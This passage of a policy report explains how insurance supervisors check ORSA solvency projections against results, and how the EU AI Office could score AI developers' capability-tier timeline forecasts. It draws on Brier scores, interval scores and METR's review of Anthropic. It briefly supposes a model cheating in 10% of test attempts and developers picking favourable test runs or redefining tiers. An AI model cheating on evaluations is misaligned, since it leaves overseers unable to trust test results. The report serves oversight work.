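A supervisor can compare projected and actual solvency ratios because EU law defines both own funds and the SCR, and insurers must use Solvency II valuation principles when they project whether they will meet the requirement. A projected ratio of 144% and an actual one of 137% therefore measure the same thing. However, EIOPA warns that an insurer's estimate of its overall solvency needs is not readily comparable with the SCR, since the insurer may choose another confidence level, look further ahead or count management actions.

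### Splitting the gap

In an analysis of change, the supervisor starts with the projected ratio, replaces one projected figure at a time with the actual one, and notes how far the ratio moves at each step.

The invented home and motor insurer projected own funds of €156 million and an SCR of €108 million for the end of year one, a ratio of 144.4%. Suppose own funds turn out to be €153 million and the SCR €112 million. The actual ratio is then 136.6%, which is 7.8 points lower. With actual own funds and the projected SCR, the ratio is 153/108, or 141.7%, so lower own funds account for 2.8 points of the fall. The higher SCR accounts for the other 5.1 points, from 141.7% to 136.6%. The two parts add up to 7.9 rather than 7.8 because of rounding.

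The split depends on the order. If the supervisor replaces the SCR first, it explains 5.2 points and own funds explain 2.7. The effect attributed to own funds changes between the two orders by

(F₁ − F₀) × (1/S₁ − 1/S₀)

where F₀ and S₀ are the projected own funds and SCR, and F₁ and S₁ are the actual ones. Here that is only 0.1 points, but it grows quickly when both figures are far off. If own funds had come out at €120 million and the SCR at €135 million, own funds would explain 33 points of the gap in one order and 27 in the other. The supervisor should therefore use the same order every year or take the average of the two.

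"Lower own funds" is not much of an explanation, so the supervisor needs to go down another level. Suppose premiums, expenses and the dividend were all as planned. Claims were €6 million higher than expected, which cost €4.5 million after tax relief at 25%, and investments earned €2 million more, or €1.5 million after tax. The SCR rose because the insurer bought more shares than it had planned:

| Figures replaced so far | Own funds (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Solvency ratio | Change in points |
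|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 108 | 144.4% | |
| Claims | 151.5 | 108 | 140.3% | −4.2 |
| Claims and investment return | 153 | 108 | 141.7% | +1.4 |
| Claims, investment return and market risk | 153 | 112 | 136.6% | −5.1 |

The insurer's claims forecast was worse than the 2.8 points suggested, because good investment returns offset a third of the damage. Buying shares raised market risk from the planned €54 million to almost €60 million. This is a different kind of miss, because the board could have prevented it. The supervisor might ask whether the directors already had the purchase in mind when they approved the plan.

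### Carrying the error forward

The eight-point miss in year one matters most because it suggests a larger miss later. Claims were 73% of premiums instead of the planned 70%. If that continues, and the extra market risk grows with the business, the ratio at the end of year three will be about 119%, almost 15 points below the projected 133% and well below the board's 130% target.

The supervisor can now check how much growth in own funds the next ORSA assumes. If the insurer still projects 133% for the same date, with the SCR growing by 8% a year from its new level, own funds must grow by about €21 million in two years, compared with €12 million in the old plan. There may be a good reason for the faster growth, such as a price rise that has already taken effect, but the insurer should have to give it.

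The year-one claims figure will also change, because part of it is a loss reserve. If the insurer adds €4 million to that reserve in year three, the supervisor should count the increase against the year-one forecast rather than the year-three one.

### Changed plans and management actions

The comparison is less useful if the insurer is no longer running the business it described. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *European Actuarial Note on ESAP 3 and ORSA*, an educational document for actuaries, lists events that could call for a new assessment during the year, including closing a product line, buying reinsurance, a mass cancellation of policies and a 20% fall in share prices. The supervisor should separate the insurer's own decisions, such as the first two, from events that happen to it. It can ask the insurer to recalculate the old projection with the decisions the insurer actually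 took, then treat the remaining gap between projection and results as forecasting error.

That separation is never perfect, because insurers often change their plans after their forecasts go wrong. An insurer that stops selling a policy in June because claims are too high has made a decision, but one it wouldn't have needed to make if its forecast had been right. A cancelled dividend can also hide a forecasting error, so the supervisor should reverse the effect of any such action before judging the forecast.

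When an insurer revises a projection, the supervisor should keep the original figure and compare each with the outcome. An insurer that files a new ORSA in September and accurately projects its December capital has shown only that it can project three months ahead.

Changes in the insurer's model and in the rules also need separate steps. Otherwise, the smaller risk margin that applies from January 2027 could make an optimistic projection under the old rules look accurate.

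### Too few years

One miss rarely shows that an insurer is biased. Suppose its one-year projections are too high by five points on average, but good and bad luck typically moves each result by eight points in either direction. The number of annual results the supervisor needs before the bias is twice the standard error of the average is about

(2 × 8 / 5)² ≈ 10

If a supervisor waits ten years to check an insurer's projections, the managers and the business will have changed by then. Longer projections are harder to check because they overlap. Ten annual three-year projections cover only three or four separate periods, and small insurers that move to an ORSA every two years will produce half as many projections.

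The supervisor can speed this up by comparing insurers with each other. If similar insurers missed their projections by six points in the same year, mostly because bond prices fell, an insurer that missed by eight has only two points of its own to explain. If subtracting the average miss of similar insurers halves the random part, from eight points to four, the same formula gives fewer than three years. But if every insurer was too optimistic about the same thing, subtracting the average removes the error the supervisor most needs to see.

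### Testing a stress that never happened

When the projected stress doesn't happen, the supervisor can test the calculation by changing its inputs. For example, it could ask for the result of a storm whose losses exceed the limit of the insurer's reinsurance. If the insurer's own loss rises only in proportion to the total loss, the model leaves out that limit.

American regulators have considered a similar procedure. US state regulators set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). NAIC's *Joint Conference Call* (2020), a set of meeting papers, contains proposed changes to two handbooks for officials who review ORSAs. In one procedure, an examiner or actuary changes a capital model's inputs and discusses the effect on its outputs with the insurer. The proposal encourages examiners to review the insurer's own validation of the model first and to run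 their own tests only where conditions warrant it. That saves time, but a supervisor that relies on the insurer's validation should at least test the one or two assumptions that decide whether the insurer passes.

A supervisor can spot an odd result by comparing insurers, without rerunning their projections. If four insurers with similar bonds expect a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates to cost them 6% of the bonds' value, and a fifth expects 2%, the fifth may hold bonds that mature sooner, or it may have made a mistake. Its list of assets should show which. Agreement among the five would be less informative, because they may all have bought the same model.

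A common stress test, such as the EU's in 2024, removes another source of difference because insurers can't choose a mild scenario. The supervisor can also compare an insurer's result with its ORSA. The invented insurer lost €18 million in its own market scenario. Suppose the same markets fall twice as far in a common test, and the insurer reports a loss of only €20 million. Financial contracts may have kept the loss from doubling, but the insurer should be able to name them. But a common test can't show that the losses are right, because each insurer still calculates its own.

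A supervisor can check a projection only against a real shock, but it can be a past one. The supervisor can ask the insurer to run its model on its portfolio from the end of 2021, using the actual inflation and interest rates of 2022, and compare the calculated loss with the actual loss before management actions. Frame, Gerardi and Willen used this method to expose the faults in the American mortgage model. The insurer should estimate the model only from data up to 2021, so that the test doesn't use events the model was fitted to.

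When insurers simulate thousands of outcomes, a supervisor can also count how many end up above a level they were unlikely to exceed. Missouri's insurance department, in a comment letter in NAIC's *Joint Meeting of the Group Solvency Issues (E) Working Group* (2026), describes how such an insurer can use its simulations to find the reserve that it has a 95% chance of not exceeding. If 100 insurers each report that figure, about five should end up above their own. Fifteen would be very unlikely by chance if their results were independent. But one burst of inflation could push all 15 over at once, so the supervisor would want to repeat the count over several years.

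### What insurers have to report about their misses

None of EIOPA's 20 guidelines on the ORSA calls for insurers to compare their past projections with the results. Other EU rules cover parts of the comparison. Article 307 of the 2015 regulation, as first adopted, requires insurers to compare their underwriting performance with their projections and explain significant deviations in the regular supervisory report, which is separate from the ORSA. Under the directive, insurers must also regularly compare the best estimates in their technical provisions with experience, and those with internal models must test the models' results in the same way. The new climate rules require insurers to consider how well their earlier tools performed. An insurer could comply with all these rules without showing its supervisor, in one place, that it had projected a ratio of 144% and ended the year at 137%.

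The supervisor can ask the insurer for that comparison, which would take little work to produce. A table like the one above, with the projections made one, two and three years earlier, would fit on a page.

Handbook changes proposed in the US in 2020 include similar comparisons, but not between an insurer's capital projection and what happened. The NAIC suggested that analysts consider comparing stress results with those of earlier years and looking at what caused significant changes in risk capital, the amount an insurer needs to absorb unexpected losses. Examiners would compare an insurer's assumptions with historical results. They would also check that the capital projection covers a suitable period, allows for new business and fits the insurer's strategy.

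Comparing one filing with the next can miss a persistent error. An insurer that projects 144% every year and ends every year at 137% will look consistent. An analyst who notices the pattern has several options under NAIC's *Financial Analysis Handbook* (2026), including asking the insurer for an explanation, obtaining its business plan and requiring extra reports during the year.

The comparison is also harder in the US because insurers can measure their capital needs in different ways, including a regulatory formula, a rating agency's method or their own model. In July 2026, NAIC was considering a revised ORSA manual that would have insurers summarise how each main type of risk contributes to their current and projected capital needs. Two trade associations objected that insurers usually plan total capital rather than capital for each risk. The American Council of Life Insurers said that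 splitting the total would be impractical and approximate for policies that last for decades. This objection is fair for life insurance but much less convincing for one-year motor policies. Without a projection for each risk, a supervisor of the invented insurer would see that its SCR was €4 million too high, but would have no planned figure for market risk to compare with the actual one.

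## How could the AI Office check a developer's timeline estimate?

An insurance supervisor can compare a capital projection with the insurer's reported figures a few months after year-end. The AI Office has no such figures for a timeline estimate. It first has to find out whether any of the developer's models has exceeded the tier in the estimate, and then decide how much it can conclude about the forecast from one model doing so early or late.

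### What the AI Office can compare

The AI Office gets the estimate soon after the developer settles on it, because Measure 1.4 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues gives developers five days to send the office the unredacted Framework and every update to it.

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their Framework up to date, including the timeline estimate. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog entry, so a developer that moves its cyber estimate from 2027 to 2029 has to give a reason. The AI Office can later check whether that reason was good.

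In its regular assessment of the Framework, the developer considers how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must also list any times it failed to follow the Framework. A wrong forecast doesn't count as such a failure, so a developer could complete the assessment without mentioning that its last estimate was off by two years.

Model Reports help to establish whether a crossing has happened. They contain all the test results relevant to a model's systemic risks, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human results where those exist. The AI Office can ask for more than the minimum five random samples from each test, and often should. If a model cheats in 10% of its attempts, five samples will contain no cheating 59% of the time, while 50 samples will contain none about 0.5% of the time.

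Signatories also keep records under Measure 10.1 that the AI Office can request. To check an estimated date, the office would mainly want documents the developer wrote before it knew the outcome, such as training schedules, internal test results and the calculation behind the estimate.

The Commission has also had stronger powers under the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and further information from a provider. If these aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A provider that intentionally or negligently supplies misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are for enforcing the Act, and the timeline estimate appears only in the Code, so they are more useful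 for finding out what a model can do than for punishing a poor forecast.

Outsiders can check very little, because Measure 10.2 provides only for public summaries, which can leave out the estimate. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of a timeline estimate under the Code with what actually happened. The AI Office may have made one privately, but the Code is so recent that many of the estimated dates have probably not arrived yet.

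### Scoring a probability

If a developer forecasts a 30% chance of crossing a tier within 12 months and then crosses it, its Brier score is (1 − 0.30)², or 0.49. A forecast of 70% would have scored 0.09, and a lower score is better. If the developer doesn't cross the tier, the 30% forecast scores 0.09 and the 70% forecast scores 0.49.

A developer can't improve its expected score by reporting a probability it doesn't believe. If it believes the chance is q but reports p, it can expect a score of

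q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. Suppose it believes the chance is 30% but reports 10%, so that it can put off spending on safeguards. Its expected score gets worse, from 0.21 to 0.25. That won't deter a company that saves millions by waiting, so the AI Office has to attach some consequence to a poor record. It could, for example, press for a wider safety margin, since the Code already lists the accuracy of past assessments as something the margin should reflect.

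A good score may only mean that crossings are rare. A developer that gives 5% to each of ten crossings, none of which happens, will score 0.0025 even if it knows little about its models. The AI Office should therefore also score a simple alternative on the same events, such as a trend line drawn on the day the developer filed its estimate.

### Scoring dates and ranges

When a developer gives percentiles, the AI Office can turn each one into a yes-or-no question. The invented developer gave a 10% chance of crossing within six months, 50% within 15 and 90% within 40. If the crossing comes in month 12, the scores are:

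| Had the model crossed by | Stated chance | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Month 15 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Month 40 | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |

The average is 0.09. A rival that gave 10%, 20% and 50% for the same dates would average 0.30. If there has been no crossing by month 20, the office can score the estimates for months 6 and 15 and leave the last one open.

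A range of dates needs a different score, because a developer could make any range correct by widening it. For a range that has an 80% chance of containing the crossing, forecasters use

score = width of the range + 10 × distance between the crossing and the range

with both in months. Lower is better, and the distance is zero if the crossing falls inside the range. The 10 comes from dividing 2 by the 20% chance that the range is wrong.

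If a crossing comes in month 24, a range of 6 to 40 months scores 34. A range of 12 to 20 months scores 48, with 8 for its width and 40 for missing by four months. If the crossing had come in month 15, the narrow range would have scored 8 and the wide one still 34. The AI Office doesn't have to wait for the crossing here either. Once month 24 has passed without one, the narrow range's score is above 48 and gets worse by 10 every month.

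The AI Office should also count tiers that models have not yet crossed. Suppose a developer correctly gives its models a 50% chance of crossing a tier within 15 months for each of four risks, and after 15 months they have crossed two of the four tiers. Both crossings came before the median date, so an official who measured only those errors would conclude that the developer's dates are always too late. Including the other two tiers, which the models will cross later or never, would correct that impression.

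### How many results are enough

Suppose a developer makes ten independent forecasts and gives each crossing a 20% chance. About two crossings should happen. But even if every probability is right, the chance of four or more is

P(X ≥ 4) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] ≈ 12%

where X is the number of crossings. If the AI Office waited for five crossings before questioning the developer, it would question a good forecaster only 3% of the time. But if the true chance of each crossing was 40%, twice what the developer said, the office would miss the problem 63% of the time. A developer that makes one 12-month forecast a year for each of the four compulsory risks would need two and a half years to produce even ten results.

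The AI Office would have more results to check if it pooled forecasts from several developers. If between 5 and 15 developers forecast four risks twice a year, it would have 40 to 120 forecasts a year. If 40 independent forecasts each gave a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, the Office should expect eight crossings, give or take two or three. Sixteen would be strong evidence that developers were underestimating the speed of progress.

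These forecasts won't be independent, however. One new training method could push several developers over their cyber and biology tiers in the same year, and 12-month forecasts made six months apart cover half of the same period. If the correlation between any two results is ρ, then n forecasts give about as much information about the average error as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 forecasts are worth 4.5 independent ones, and 120 are worth 4.8. Tripling the number of forecasts hardly helps, and 16 crossings out of 40 would be only about one standard deviation above the expected eight.

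The AI Office could learn faster by also scoring the shorter-term claims that the estimate depends on. A developer that expects to reach the tier in 2029 might assume that its next training run will start in January 2027 and that the resulting model will score 60% on a particular hacking test by August. Both claims can be checked well before 2029. Getting them right wouldn't prove that the estimate is right, but a developer that gets both wrong should have to revise its estimate or explain why the errors don't affect it.

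### If the tier changes

A developer can redefine a tier before the forecast date arrives. Suppose it forecasts a 40% chance of reaching a 160-hour cyber tier by December 2027. In June it moves the tier to 320 hours, and in October it has a model that can handle 200-hour tasks. The forecast scores 0.36 under the old definition and 0.16 under the new one. The change improves the developer's score, even though the developer may have had a good reason for it.

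Anthropic's safety levels, which are separate from the Code's tiers, show how a change like this can escape notice. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. It released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its policy included capability thresholds for Level 4, although the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had originally promised. The main version history didn't clearly show that Anthropic had dropped the commitment, but a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it.

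The Code's changelog should make such changes easier to find. The AI Office could then score each forecast under the definition that applied when the developer made it. To get the evidence for this, it should ask the developer to keep running the old tests until the forecast date has passed, or at least to judge each new model against both the old and new definitions.

### If the developer judges its own crossing

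A developer that forecast a late date has a reason to call an early result inconclusive, and it may not even need to distort the evidence to do so. Suppose a model reaches a tier if it succeeds at at least 10 of 20 tasks, and its true success rate is exactly 50%. It will reach the threshold in 59% of test runs. If the developer can run the test three times and choose which result to report, it has about an 80% chance of getting at least one result below the threshold.

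The AI Office could ask the developer to state in advance which test it will use, how many times it will run it, what score counts as crossing the threshold, and who will check the result. Independent evaluators should run the test in the closest cases. Because companies also classify models as dangerous when they can't rule it out, the office should record both when the developer began to treat a model as being in the tier and when it had good evidence that the model was. The office can then score each forecast against the event it predicted.

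### If the model is unreleased

A Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, which may be months after the developer first has it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a limited set of partners could use them. If a tier had been set at the level of these models, a forecast giving a 70% chance of reaching it by the end of April would have scored 0.09 using the February date and 0.49 using the June date.

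The AI Office can ask for a list of all the developer's models, released or not, with the date each finished training and its best results on the tests for the tier. Much of this information should already exist because signatories must run lighter tests throughout a model's development. They set the trigger points for these tests in the Framework, and can base them on dates, stages of development or amounts of computing power.

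### If the developer pauses

A developer that stops training to finish its safeguards shouldn't get a worse record for doing so. The AI Office could separate the forecast from the decision by asking for the chance that the developer will carry out its training plan, and the chance of a crossing in either case. Suppose the developer gives an 80% chance of carrying out the plan, a 50% chance of crossing if it does, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of crossing is

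0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 5% = 41%

If the developer pauses, the office scores the 20% chance the developer gave to pausing and the 5% chance it gave to a crossing if it paused. The office does not score the 50% chance the developer gave to a crossing without a pause.

If forecasts interrupted by a safety pause are left out, a developer whose forecast is going badly could call any delay a safety pause. Recital (d) allows plans to change, but the office can still ask for the dated decision to pause and for records of how the developer used its chips. Leaving these forecasts out also biases the rest. Developers are most likely to pause when a crossing looks close, so the remaining forecasts will contain too few crossings and seem too pessimistic about safety.

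### If the forecast is vague or anonymous

The Code lets a developer give a range of dates without a probability. The AI Office could invite every signatory to add its chance of crossing within 6, 12 and 24 months. If a developer declined, the office could notify it that the range would be treated as an 80% range unless the developer named another figure. "Between January 2027 and December 2032" would then score 72 for its width in months alone, which would give the developer a reason to be more exact.

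If signatories pool their forecasts anonymously, as their Taskforce has discussed, the AI Office could score the group but not each developer. Suppose four developers give a 10% chance that at least one company will cross a common threshold within a year, and a fifth gives 60%. The average is 20%. If the crossing happens, the pooled forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 (lower is better), while the fifth developer alone would have scored 0.16 and the others 0.81 each. The AI Office would see only the pooled score, so it wouldn't know which developer's forecasts to trust more next time.

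One remedy is to give each developer a code name that stays the same from round to round, with an independent organiser keeping the list of names. Another is for each developer to file a cryptographic hash of its answer, a short code that can be calculated from the answer but can't be turned back into it. When the result is known, the developer reveals its answer, and the office checks that it produces the same code. The developer would have to add a long random string to the answer before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could calculate the codes for every percentage from 0 to 100 and find the match.

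### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR has made the most thorough outside check so far of a developer's pace of progress, at Anthropic's invitation. It examined much of the evidence the AI Office would need, though it wasn't scoring a dated forecast or working for the office.

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, according to thezvi.

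METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, depended on how it did the analysis. Bot Mutiny adds that other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

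A timeline estimate would depend heavily on the choice of analysis. Suppose a developer expected to reach its next tier in 18 months at the old pace. It would take about nine and a half months at 1.9 times that pace, more than 16 months at 1.1 times, and about six months at 2.9 times. METR's data could show that the 18-month estimate was probably too long, but couldn't establish the correct one.

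Including unreleased models changed the measured pace only slightly. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In the 18-month example, the difference is about a month. But The Indian Express reports that three of those models had finished training between July and October. Any of them could have crossed a tier without appearing in public data.

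Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain too. It saw no convincing evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would slow progress in the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation.

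Staff surveys gave much more dramatic results. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered informal polls with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR had raised similar objections to Anthropic's February risk report, criticising the survey's sample size and question framing. It also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. The AI Office should be equally wary of a timeline estimate that relies on staff surveys.

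For that February review, METR also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In October, METR again questioned Anthropic's risk-report methodology but affirmed that the risk was low, according to a heading in the thezvi post. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but METR was less sure than Anthropic that the research threshold had not yet been crossed.

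Readers can't fully check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted parts of the original report, which was about 100 pages long. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. These terms at least let readers know where they had to trust METR.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision, partly because the missing details were commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason to withhold details from a regulator, which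 has to keep what it receives confidential.

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Five days later Anthropic announced in its share prospectus that it had met the research threshold but was still assessing the data. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the analysis since.

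The AI Office may not receive METR's full report automatically, because Measure 7.4 covers available reports from outside evaluators who tested the model, and METR was mainly studying the company's pace of research. The Commission could ask Anthropic for the unredacted version if it needed it to assess compliance with the Act. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic took about half a person-year of work, so checking 15 developers as thoroughly once a year would take about eight full-time staff.
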